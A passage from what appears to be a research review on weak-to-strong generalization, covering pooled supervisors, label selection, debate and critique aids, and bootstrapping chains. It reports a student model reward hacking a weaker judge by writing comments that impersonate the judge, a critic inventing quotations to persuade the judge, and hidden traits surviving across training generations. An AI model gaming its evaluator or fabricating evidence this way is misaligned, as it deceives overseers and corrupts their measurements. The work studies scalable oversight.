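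Cui and colleagues report that two supervisors typically gave the same answer about 75% of the time, and conclude that the supervisors complement each other well. But independent supervisors with these accuracies would agree only 59% of the time. An agreement of 75% implies that both supervisors were wrong on about 16% of the questions, twice as many as expected by chance, and that their errors had a correlation of about 0.39, the same as in Kohli's panel.

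They also calculated PGR against each supervisor separately and averaged the results, which gave 83% for the best student. PGR against the combined labels would be lower. For example, it would be 67% if a vote of the five supervisors were right 80% of the time. The student probably still beat the combined supervisor, because a vote of even five independent supervisors with these accuracies would be right only about 85% of the time.

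The Bayesian method also performed best on a second set of questions, on reading comprehension, and on a task in which models extract details such as times and names from a request. On the extraction task, Cui and colleagues also had the supervisors jointly choose one output for the student to learn from. This worked well with three supervisors, but with five the student's score fell from 0.703 to 0.671, no better than some of the supervisors. The main cause was one model that was bad at scoring the proposed outputs. When they let that model propose outputs but not score them, the student's score recovered to 0.706.

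### Choosing which labels to use

Voting fails when only one supervisor knows the answer. Liu and Alahi (2024) studied such a case in *Co-Supervised Learning* by dividing the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection among up to eight specialist supervisors, each a version of AlexNet. With eight supervisors, each knew only 125 categories, so seven were bound to be wrong about any photograph.

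Their method uses the student to pick the specialist. The student first trains on labels from one generalist. Then, for each photograph, the method chooses the specialist whose label is closest to the student's current prediction, discards labels that are too unlikely according to the student's predictions, and trains the student again. The process repeats with narrower specialists. If the method had always chosen the right specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists would have added more than 5 points to the accuracy of the labels. Using the student to choose achieved about two thirds of that gain.

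On ImageNet, PGR was more than 15% higher than with the generalist alone. On a second collection, where each of six specialists handled one style of image, such as sketches or paintings, it was 14% to 17% higher than with a single supervisor. Neither result shows whether the student copied fewer mistakes. A student that chooses the labels closest to its own predictions could reject many mistaken labels when those predictions are right. But if it had already learned from the generalist to label cows on beaches as camels, it would choose labels from specialists that made the same mistake and discard the correct ones.

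Another approach is to keep the labels on which supervisors agree. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Expert labels for such steps are expensive, so they used several automatic labellers. A large model judged each step under three different prompts. Three smaller models tried to complete the reasoning from that step, and each counted the step as correct if enough of its attempts reached the known final answer. The majority judgment became the label. The trained model then picked the best of eight attempts at each test question. Its choices had an average F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 68.5%, compared with 66.9% when the training labels came from a single source.

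Chan and colleagues then sorted the labels by two kinds of consensus: whether the labellers agreed on a step, and whether they agreed on the 20 most similar steps. About 62% of the labels had both kinds, and training on only those gave nearly the same score as training on all of them. A selection of 100,000 reasoning chains, balanced to include all four combinations of high and low consensus, scored about 64.5% on cells of a type the student had not trained on, compared with 64.0% for the full set of 351,000. So the main benefit was that the student needed less data. They didn't measure copying, and they compared their results with other training methods rather than with the accuracy of the combined labels.

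Neither kind of consensus can detect a shared error. If all the labellers call every cow on a beach a camel, they agree on each photograph and on all the similar ones, so the wrong labels look as reliable as possible. In the five-person example, keeping only unanimous answers would raise the share of wrong labels from 18.5% under a simple vote to 32%, and would keep only 47% of the questions. The five people always agree when they share a mistake, but on other questions at least one of them usually makes an independent mistake, so the answer isn't unanimous.

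Real supervisors share only some of their mistakes. Kohli's panel was wrong on 28% of all questions but only 9% of those where it was unanimous, so keeping only the unanimous answers would have improved the labels a lot. But if the nine models had made their mistakes independently, they would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer, so the mistakes left after such filtering are nearly all shared errors rather than coincidences.

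Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead chose labels by estimating which were correct. Their trust function is a small network that reads a supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer and predicts whether the answer is right. They trained it on a benchmark with known answers, applied it to other benchmarks, and kept the labels it rated highest. On general-knowledge questions, about 98% of the labels they kept were right, although the supervisor scored only 52.6% on the tests.

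They also tried keeping questions on which two supervisors agreed. The table compares the accuracy of students trained on equal numbers of examples:

| Student | Random selection | Two supervisors agree | Trust function | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 69.3% | 70.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 74.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
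| Qwen3, 14 billion | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Selecting by agreement helped the OLMo2 students but did worse than random selection for the Qwen3 students. The trust function did better than both methods in every case. All these students were far more accurate than their supervisors after training, but most already were before it.

A trust function can reject a mistake that every supervisor makes, because it is trained on correct answers rather than on agreement among supervisors. But it needs ground truth for a similar task. It worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

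The gains also don't necessarily mean that the students copied fewer mistakes. On chess, the trust function favoured easy puzzles, which seems to have helped the smaller students for reasons unrelated to mistakes. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the 4.7% of selected chess labels that differed from the official solutions, the largest student's score fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%. A chess engine rated many of the replaced moves as better than the official ones, so the labels that differed weren't always mistakes.

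### Weighting supervisors by what the student inherits

If some supervisors are better than others, it seems natural to give the more accurate ones more weight. Li and Cai show that this can be the wrong choice for the student. Their theory covers students that learn from a weighted average of the supervisors' labels, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1. For the simplest kind, a projection student with unlimited labels, the formula for one supervisor extends to several:

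$$\text{student's squared error} = \lVert Qf\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \sum_j w_j\,Pe_j\Big\rVert^2$$

As before, $f$ is the truth, $P$ keeps what the student can represent and $Q$ keeps what it can't. The error of supervisor $j$ is $e_j$. The first term doesn't depend on the supervisors. The second depends only on the part of their errors that the student can represent, which may partly cancel or reinforce each other when averaged. The rest of their error is misfit, which the student filters out.

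This explains the earlier example, in which supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produced students with errors of 3 and 6. These numbers could arise if the supervisors' error has one component of 4 units and another of 1, and the student misses 2 units of the truth. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the smaller component, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the larger one.

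The best weights change in the same way. Suppose one labeller has a squared error of 4, all from a simple habit that the student can learn, and another has a squared error of 10, of which the student can learn only 1 unit. If their errors are uncorrelated, the most accurate average gives the first labeller 5/7 of the weight and the second 2/7, and the student inherits 2.1 units of error. The best average for the student gives the first 1/5 and the second 4/5, and the student inherits only 0.8 units. The less accurate labeller should get most of the weight because the student will filter out most of her mistakes. Li and Cai prove that using the accuracy-based weights instead of the best ones can multiply the student's error by an arbitrarily large factor, counting only the error above what no weighting can remove.

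### What disagreement cannot reveal

An experimenter without ground truth might hope to find the right weights by studying where the supervisors disagree. Li and Cai construct two situations in which this is impossible. Each question has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, and each feature is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The supervisors and the truth are weighted sums of these features, with the following coefficients:

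| | $u$ | $z$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisor 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Truth in situation A | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Truth in situation B | −½ | 0 | −1 |

The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. Its squared error in situation A is

$$\big(2(w_1-w_2)-\tfrac12\big)^2 + 1 + 1$$

where the first 1 comes from $z$ and the second from $v$. The error is smallest, at 2, when supervisor 1 has a weight of 5/8 and supervisor 2 has 3/8. In situation B, the best weights are the other way round, and using the weights from A would raise the error to 3. But the supervisors give the same answers in both situations, and so does any student trained on them. No amount of unlabelled data can tell the experimenter which situation is real. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both, and Li and Cai prove that no method without clean labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss from choosing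 the wrong weights.

The feature $z$ is the supervisors' common error. Both of them include it, and the truth doesn't. It disappears when we subtract one supervisor's answers from the other's:

$$(f+e_1)-(f+e_2) = e_1-e_2$$

Disagreement between supervisors therefore shows only how their errors differ. Adding the same amount to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error would leave all their answers unchanged. In the photographs, five labellers who call a cow on a beach a camel give the same answers as five who correctly label a camel on a beach. Reweighting the supervisors doesn't reduce the shared error $z$, because weights that add up to 1 leave it unchanged in the average.

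Some statistical methods estimate supervisors' reliability from their agreement, but they usually assume that the supervisors err independently given the right answer. Kohli tried the best-known of these, the Dawid–Skene method, on his panel of nine models. It raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on one dataset and lowered it from 72.0% to 70.7% on another. At best, it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

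### What a few clean labels add

A small number of clean labels, meaning labels known to be correct apart from random noise, can be enough to choose the weights. In the two situations above, the experimenter needs to estimate only the average product of the truth and the difference between the two supervisors' students. That difference is $4u$, so the average product is 2 in situation A and −2 in situation B. With 64 noise-free clean labels, the estimate has a standard error of 0.5, which is small enough to tell the two situations apart easily.

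With $m$ supervisors, the experimenter needs at most $m-1$ such numbers, however large the student is. Li and Cai show that estimating them from $n$ clean labels costs the student an expected extra squared error of at most

$$\frac{(m-1)\,v^2}{n}$$

compared with the best possible weights, where $v^2$ is an upper limit on the labels' average squared size. For five supervisors, 400 clean labels and $v^2 = 1$, this is 0.01.

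Clean labels used in this way still don't remove an error that all the supervisors share. In the example, the best weights leave $z$ in the student's answers. To correct it, the experimenter would have to train the student on clean labels for questions where the error occurs, and a random sample may contain very few such questions. If one photograph in 500 shows a cow on a beach, there is a 45% chance that 400 randomly chosen photographs include none. Looking for such cases deliberately would be better, but that requires some idea of what the supervisors get wrong.

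With enough clean labels, training the student on them alone can work better than using them to weight the supervisors. The supervisors are most useful when clean labels are scarce relative to the task's complexity and some average of the supervisors is close to the truth.

These results are for squared error and linear students. In that setting, training on a weighted average of the supervisors' labels gives the same model as taking that weighted average of the students trained on each supervisor. This equivalence doesn't hold for a language model whose weights all change during fine-tuning, and it doesn't cover majority votes, which aren't weighted averages. The argument that disagreement between supervisors doesn't reveal their shared errors applies without linearity, but the formulas for the best weights and the number of clean labels needed depend on it.

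Li and Cai's experiments are also entirely synthetic. In one simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. The experiments don't show which case real supervisors resemble.

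## Giving the supervisor help from AI

Pooling supervisors can't remove a mistake that all of them make, but an AI helper might have information that none of them has. Different forms of help suit different mistakes. If the woman who labels photographs judged a cow by its background, a *critique* of her label could point out that the animal has no hump. If she doesn't know how cows and camels differ, she could learn it from *background knowledge* or retrieved evidence. If she tends to believe any answer that a model states confidently, a *debate* between two copies of a model would show her the case for each answer. None of these would help with a question she couldn't understand even after an explanation. Christiano and colleagues expected a student that imitates an assisted person to go wrong on such questions.

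### When a critique improves the labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge read the first copy's defence of its answer without a response from the second copy.

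In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge accepted wrong answers less often (by 7.3 to 10.0 points) and rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic helped only if it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and only if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument brought no further benefit after the first critique.

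Elasky and colleagues did not train a student, so their results apply only to the labels. A student might already correct the mistakes that a critique removes.

### Debate transcripts for the supervisor

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained students on labels that supervisors produced with AI help. (This is a different Lang from the one who developed the theory of expansion.) The supervisors were Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 14 billion. The helper was the student model before any fine-tuning.

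For each yes/no question, two copies of the helper argued over whether a proposed answer was correct, with the sides assigned at random. The first copy made its case, the second made the opposite case and listed flaws in the first copy's argument, and the first then replied. Lang and colleagues added the transcript to the question and fine-tuned a supervisor on the combined text with ground-truth labels. They trained four such supervisors, each on transcripts from a different run of the debates, and used their average prediction as the label for the student.

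The tasks were science questions (SciQ), two kinds of reading comprehension (BoolQ and CosmosQA) and judgments of chatbot replies (Anthropic-HH). The table shows accuracy in per cent, with PGR in brackets.

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided supervisor | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Its student | 91.5 (44) | 88.0 (51) | 88.2 (30) | 49.5 (35) |
| Its student, with the confidence loss | 91.4 (41) | 88.2 (56) | 87.9 (17) | 49.5 (35) |
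| Student of one supervisor with debates | 91.7 (50) | 88.2 (56) | 88.4 (39) | 49.5 (35) |
| Student of four supervisors with the same debates | 91.8 (53) | 88.3 (59) | 88.4 (39) | 49.7 (45) |
| Student of four supervisors with different debates | 92.6 (76) | 88.7 (69) | 88.8 (57) | 50.2 (70) |
| Ceiling model | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

The full method did best on every task, but its gains over naive training look larger in PGR than in accuracy, where they are 0.6 to 1.1 points. The Anthropic-HH result means very little because even the ceiling model barely beat the score of about 50% that guessing would get on a balanced yes/no task. The PGR of 70% there is therefore 70% of a very small gap in accuracy.

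Giving a single supervisor debate transcripts improved the student by only 0.2 points at most. Pooling four supervisors that had read the same transcripts added at most another 0.2. Most of the gain came from giving each supervisor different transcripts. Lang and colleagues didn't test four supervisors without transcripts, so we can't fully separate the effect of debate from that of pooling. But their results suggest that sampling the larger model's arguments several times helped.

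They also tried two other forms of help. In *consultancy*, one copy of the helper argues for an answer chosen at random. In *market-making*, it argues against the answer the unaided supervisor would have chosen. Students did worse with either than with the full debate method, but the difference from debate under a single supervisor was never more than 0.6 points. Debates longer than three turns made the student slightly worse, apparently because the helper handled long transcripts poorly. Adding a fourth supervisor helped noticeably, but a fifth and sixth made little difference.

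All these PGR figures use the *unaided* supervisor as the baseline, and the paper doesn't give the aided supervisors' accuracy. If the four aided supervisors together were right on 92% of the science questions, their student's PGR measured against them would be (92.6 − 92)/(93.4 − 92), or 43%, about the same as under naive training without help. The student would then have improved only as much as we would expect from better labels.

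### Background knowledge

Sang and colleagues, whose experiments with pooled supervisors are described above, did report the accuracy of their assisted labels. Their supervisor was a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model that had not been trained on the task. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was both the helper and the student. For each science question, the helper wrote relevant background, and the supervisor used it to judge the proposed answer.

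| | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Background knowledge from a helper AI made the supervisor 7.3 points more accurate but the student only 2.2 points more accurate, probably because the student had already been correcting many of the mistakes that the helper fixed. These figures don't show whether the student copied a smaller share of the supervisor's remaining mistakes. If the student made mistakes only where the supervisor did, it copied 54% of the supervisor's mistakes without the helper and 61% with it. But either rate could be much lower, because some of the student's mistakes may have been its own.

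Debate made the labels worse. In one example, Sang and colleagues asked the supervisor whether organic chemistry is the study of the chemistry of hydrogen. It correctly answered no when given only the question, but answered yes when also given arguments for both sides. They suggest that the context was too long for such a small model, and that the untuned helper followed the debate instructions poorly. Lang and colleagues avoided at least the first problem by using a larger supervisor and training it to read the transcripts.

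*Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li, 2025) describes a more structured form of help, in which the strong model writes a small decision tree for each item and the weak model picks the most informative parts of the tree to decide on a label. The method performed well on six preference datasets.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reverses the roles by having the weak model comment on the strong model's answers. The strong model then trains to give the answers it would have given with those comments, but without seeing them. The weak model supplies no labels, so the strong model has no wrong labels to copy, although the comments could still mislead it.

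### Help throughout training

In the experiments so far, the supervisor labelled a fixed set of questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which the supervisor keeps judging new answers as the student learns. The student was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that solved competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each final answer, and the student earned reward when the judge marked it correct.

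When the judge had no help, the student learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In its solutions, it began writing comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the aided condition, before the judge decided, a critic argued that the solution was wrong. The critic was the student model with a different prompt, and it received whatever share of the reward the solution lost. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the student kept its peak accuracy instead of declining.

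That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a student trained on ground truth. Kenton and colleagues report that the critic recovered 45% of the performance gap, but they measure the gap from the student trained without a critic. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems on its own. With that as the baseline, the critic raised PGR from 56% to 76%.

Some of the delay in reward hacking may be due to slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs for stability, and only about half of each batch trained the student to solve problems. Still, when they weakened the judge, it stayed accurate for longer when the student could reply to the critic than with the critique alone, which suggests that the arguments mattered too.

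The critic also made mistakes of its own. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. The critic was rewarded for persuading the judge, and training of this kind doesn't automatically make a critic more honest.

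Students also seem to have learned to exploit the judge more easily than they learned mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the data, students trained on ground truth did much worse on new problems than on their training problems, while students trained on the judge's verdicts were nearly as good at convincing it on new problems as on training ones. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the mistakes an aided judge still makes may be very easy for students to learn.

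### People with simple aids

All the supervisors so far were models. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple aids help people judge a model's answers in fields they don't know well. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer. Everyone gave a new estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and then gave a final estimate.

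GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have done slightly better than either group.

The aid didn't reduce over-reliance. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer by about the same amount. When it was right, the group with the research questions moved towards it less. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their own research. Many took it as confirmation when they found no contrary evidence. Experts thought only 39% of the research questions about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer, so better questions might have helped.

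An earlier experiment gave a little more support to debate. In it, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a language model, and half of them first read arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, while the model alone was right 75%. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most for over-reliance.

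They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people were more often right when they talked to the model less. These people may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This produces more accurate labels, but when a person defers, the label repeats any mistake the model makes.

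*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found similar behaviour among people who corrected labels that an AI system had already filled in. Annotators with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, and paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference.

### When the helper is related to the student

No study seems to have compared a student's copy rate after training on labels made with and without AI help. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret, because in the main experiments above the helper and the student were, or started out as, the same model. The helper's mistakes enter the labels, and the student may already make the same ones.

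Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 300 wrong. The helper, which is the same model as the student, would get 100 wrong, including 50 of those 300. When the two disagree, the supervisor switches to the helper's answer 80% of the time.

| | Questions | Wrong labels without help | Wrong labels with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the supervisor is wrong | 250 | 250 | 50 |
| Only the helper is wrong | 50 | 0 | 40 |
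| Both are wrong | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Neither is wrong | 650 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 140 |

Help raises the accuracy of the labels from 70% to 86%. A student that ignores its supervisor's mistakes and always gives its own answer, which is the same as the helper's, gets the same 100 questions wrong whichever labels it trains on. Without help, its mistakes match 50 of the supervisor's 300, a copy rate of 17%. With help, they match 90 of 140, so the copy rate nearly quadruples to 64% even though the student copies nothing.

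An imitator would repeat all the supervisor's mistakes with or without help, so the two kinds of student can still be told apart, but on fewer questions. Without help, they give different answers to the 300 questions on which the supervisor and helper disagree. With help, they differ only on the 60 where the supervisor rejected the helper's advice. The advice was wrong on ten of those, so the imitator would be right and the truth reporter wrong. If the supervisor always took the advice, the two students would give the same answers.

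The excess copy rate only partly solves this problem. If the ceiling model made the same 90 mistakes, subtracting them would correctly give zero. But the ceiling model trains on ground truth, which may correct some of the original beliefs that the assisted labels confirm. If the ceiling model avoids 40 of the 90 mistakes, the truth-reporting student will appear to have an excess copy rate of 29 percentage points. The confidence loss wouldn't remove these mistakes either, because it strengthens what the student already believes.

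Real supervisors can depend heavily on their helpers. In the pairings where a critic helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), concludes that judges were probably mostly accepting the critic's view without scrutiny. With one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop was probably because the critic tended to be wrong on harder questions.

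One remedy is to use a helper from another model family. If an outside helper makes 90 mistakes in the labels, and the student would make only 30 of them on its own, then a student that repeats all 90 is probably copying. But models from different families still share many errors, and if the student is the most capable model available, there may be no suitable outsider. An outside helper may also be less useful. In preliminary trials, Kenton and colleagues found that using fixed outside models as critics worked no better than having no critic. This may be because the critics didn't train alongside the student, rather than because they were outsiders.

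Another remedy is to record the supervisor's label for each question both with and without help, and train one student on each set. In the example, comparing the two sets identifies the 40 mistakes that the helper introduced. If the student trained on unaided labels also makes these mistakes, they probably reflect its own beliefs. If only the student trained on assisted labels makes them, it probably learned them from the labels.

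This takes little extra work when the supervisor is a model, apart from training a second student. With people, it roughly doubles the labelling work. If the same person labels twice, they may resist good advice because they have already committed to an answer. Using different people for the two sets avoids this, but some of the differences between the labels will then come from the people rather than the help.

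## Passing labels through intermediate models

An AI helper leaves the original supervisor in charge of the labels. Bootstrapping instead hands the labelling over to a more capable model at each step:

1. Fine-tune a small model on ground truth. This is the first supervisor.
2. Have it label a fresh set of questions, and fine-tune a slightly larger model on those labels.
3. Have the larger model label another fresh set, and fine-tune a still larger model on them.
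4. Continue until the last model in the chain is the student.

The questions should be new at every step, because students copy more of their supervisor's mistakes on the questions they trained on.

### Where chains have helped

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess puzzles, where a model has to find the best next move. With direct training, PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. They therefore split the step from supervisor to student into three smaller ones by adding two models of intermediate size, and used 50,000 new puzzles for each step.

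Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students. With direct training, accuracy levelled off as the gap between supervisor and student widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. The last student trained on the same number of labels as a directly trained student, but the whole chain used three times as many puzzles.

In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues point out that a wider gap between supervisor and student hadn't lowered PGR on those tasks, so there was little to gain from splitting it into smaller steps. If they are right, an experimenter can easily check whether a chain is worth trying by training students of several sizes directly on the first supervisor's labels and seeing whether PGR falls as the gap widens.

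The chess results look less impressive when compared with models that had no fine-tuning. The GPT-4 models were pretrained on many chess games and could already solve some of the puzzles. Some students of much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't account for the student's score before fine-tuning. If the supervisor scores 20%, the student scores 45% before fine-tuning and 40% after it, and the ceiling model scores 60%, PGR is 50% even though the labels made the student worse. Some of the benefit of bootstrapping on chess may have come from small steps doing less damage to the students' existing chess ability.

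Two studies found modest benefits from intermediate models. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), an intermediate model improved a 7-billion-parameter Mistral student and reduced its misbehaviour on cases within the student's knowledge but outside its supervisor's. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes a chain from a weak model through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini. The chain preserved some of GPT-4o mini's accuracy, but the weak model still influenced it too much.

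Uzunoğlu and colleagues used chess puzzles again, this time with a chain of Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They ran the chain once with ordinary labels and once with labels selected by a trust function, their small network for predicting which labels are right. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Student's parameters | Ordinary labels, direct | Ordinary labels, chain | Selected labels, direct | Selected labels, chain | Ground truth |
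|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.0 | 30.1 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 36.2 |
| 8 billion | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.0 | 40.1 | 37.0 |
| 14 billion | 38.1 | 39.1 | 44.1 | 48.2 | 40.0 |

With ordinary labels, the chain added only 1 point for the largest student. Direct training had already recovered 94% of the gap between the first supervisor (6.9%) and the ceiling model, leaving little for a chain to recover. With selected labels, the chain's lead over direct training grew from 1.5 points to 4.1. But a trust function takes one particular model's activations as input, so each new supervisor needed its own, trained on puzzles with known answers. This chain therefore used ground truth at every step, unlike ordinary bootstrapping.

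### A chain that did worse than direct training

More recent results on mathematics point the other way. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on problems with known answers, and each larger model in a chain learned only from the one before it. The student wrote its own solutions, and the supervisor scored every token by how likely it would have been to write it. In a second version, the score depended on how the supervisor's own training had changed that likelihood. These are the best accuracies that the students reached, in per cent:

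| | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 61.4 | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| Chain | 60.4 | 70.0 to 71.3 | 76.8 |
| Second version, direct | 65.3 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Second version, chain | 64.5 | 74.0 | 79.4 |

Every chain did worse than direct training, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones, but the differences are small and come from single runs.

The intermediate supervisors were much more accurate than the first one, but a more accurate supervisor does not always produce a better student. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% after training, compared with 39.8% for its supervisor, yet the 3-billion-parameter student learned slightly less from it than from the first supervisor. The extra 13 points probably came from knowledge the smaller model already had, which the larger student had too. In a separate comparison, a partly trained 3-billion-parameter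 supervisor with 66.0% accuracy produced a 7-billion-parameter student with 73.8%, while a fully trained supervisor half its size, with 63.6%, produced one with 77.5%.

Bao and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on solutions written by the smallest supervisor. One pass through these solutions lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy by 32 points, to near the supervisor's score. As with the chess puzzles, the student would have scored higher without the labels.

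### How a mistake travels along a chain

None of these experiments traced which of the first supervisor's mistakes reached the last student. Suppose the first supervisor makes 1,000 mistakes on a test, and each of three successive students copies 60% of those its own supervisor still makes. The first student makes 600 of them, the second 360 and the third 216. If a student trained directly by the first supervisor would also copy 60%, the chain removes almost two thirds of the mistakes that student would make.

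This estimate is too optimistic because it treats all mistakes as equally easy to copy. The mistakes that the first student copies are mostly the ones that students learn easily. Suppose half of the 1,000 mistakes follow a rule as simple as "a cow on a beach is a camel", which every student learns, while the other half are irregular and each student copies only a fifth of those in its labels. The first student still copies 500 + 100 = 600 mistakes, but the second copies 500 + 20 = 520 and the third 500 + 4 = 504. The share of mistakes that each student copies from its labels rises from 60% to 87% and then 97%, and the third student still makes about half of the original mistakes.

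More generally, if a mistake has the same probability $p$ of surviving each step, the share of all mistakes that survive $n$ steps is the average of $p^n$, and

$$\operatorname{mean}(p^n) \ge \big(\operatorname{mean}(p)\big)^n$$

With more than one step, the two sides are equal only if every mistake is equally easy to copy. If some are easier to copy than others, the simple estimate of how many mistakes survive is too low.

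Each student also adds mistakes of its own, which the next one may copy. Suppose the three students add 100, 60 and 30, and that each copies 80% of the mistakes added earlier in the chain:

| | First student | Second student | Third student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes from the first supervisor | 600 | 520 | 504 |
| Mistakes added along the chain | 100 | 140 | 142 |
| Total | 700 | 660 | 646 |
| Copy rate, compared with the model before | 60% | 86% | 93% |

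On a test of 4,000 questions, accuracy would rise at every step, from 75% for the first supervisor to 83.9% for the last student. Accuracy alone would not show that the last student repeats nearly every mistake of the model it learned from.

The linear students in Li and Cai's theory are an extreme case. If each student can represent everything that the one before it could, then with unlimited labels it reproduces that student exactly. In the earlier example, a supervisor with a squared error of 10 produced a small student with an error of 5 and a larger one with an error of 8. Passing the labels through the small student first would reduce the larger one's error to 5, because the small student filters out errors that the larger one would have copied. But the larger student would also lose 2 units of the truth that it could have learned directly from the supervisor. *What Makes a Strong Model?*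 describes the same loss in a single step, where the student discards learnable information to match a deficient supervisor. Pretrained students, by contrast, can draw on their own knowledge as well as the labels, and in the chains that Bao and colleagues ran, each student beat its supervisor.

### Tracing one trait through ten generations

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring survival, though in a different kind of chain. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model to prefer owls and had it continue random sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained words, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and repeated this for ten generations in three separate chains. Earlier research had found that a preference can pass between related models through such data, even though the data never mentions it.

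The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers to questions about choosing an animal, so later generations' mentions of owls almost certainly came from the chain. The first supervisors mentioned owls every time, the first students 55.6% of the time and the tenth generation 21.1% of the time. If each generation had mentioned owls only 55.6% as often as the one before, the tenth would have mentioned them about 0.3% of the time. Instead, the share kept at each step averaged 86% between the first and fifth generations and 93% between the fifth and tenth.

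This resembles the rising copy rate in the calculation above, but the cause may be different. The first step was unusual because it went from text about owls to numbers, which may explain much of the early drop. All the models were copies of one original, so no student was more capable than its supervisor. A preference for owls also isn't a mistake about a question with a right answer. The researchers had chosen two of the three chains because more of the data from those chains passed the filter.

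Vo and colleagues also found that a trait can persist inside a model without appearing in its output. When they removed the default system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation), the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted in the direction associated with preferring owls. A mistake that seems to disappear partway along a chain could therefore return under different conditions.

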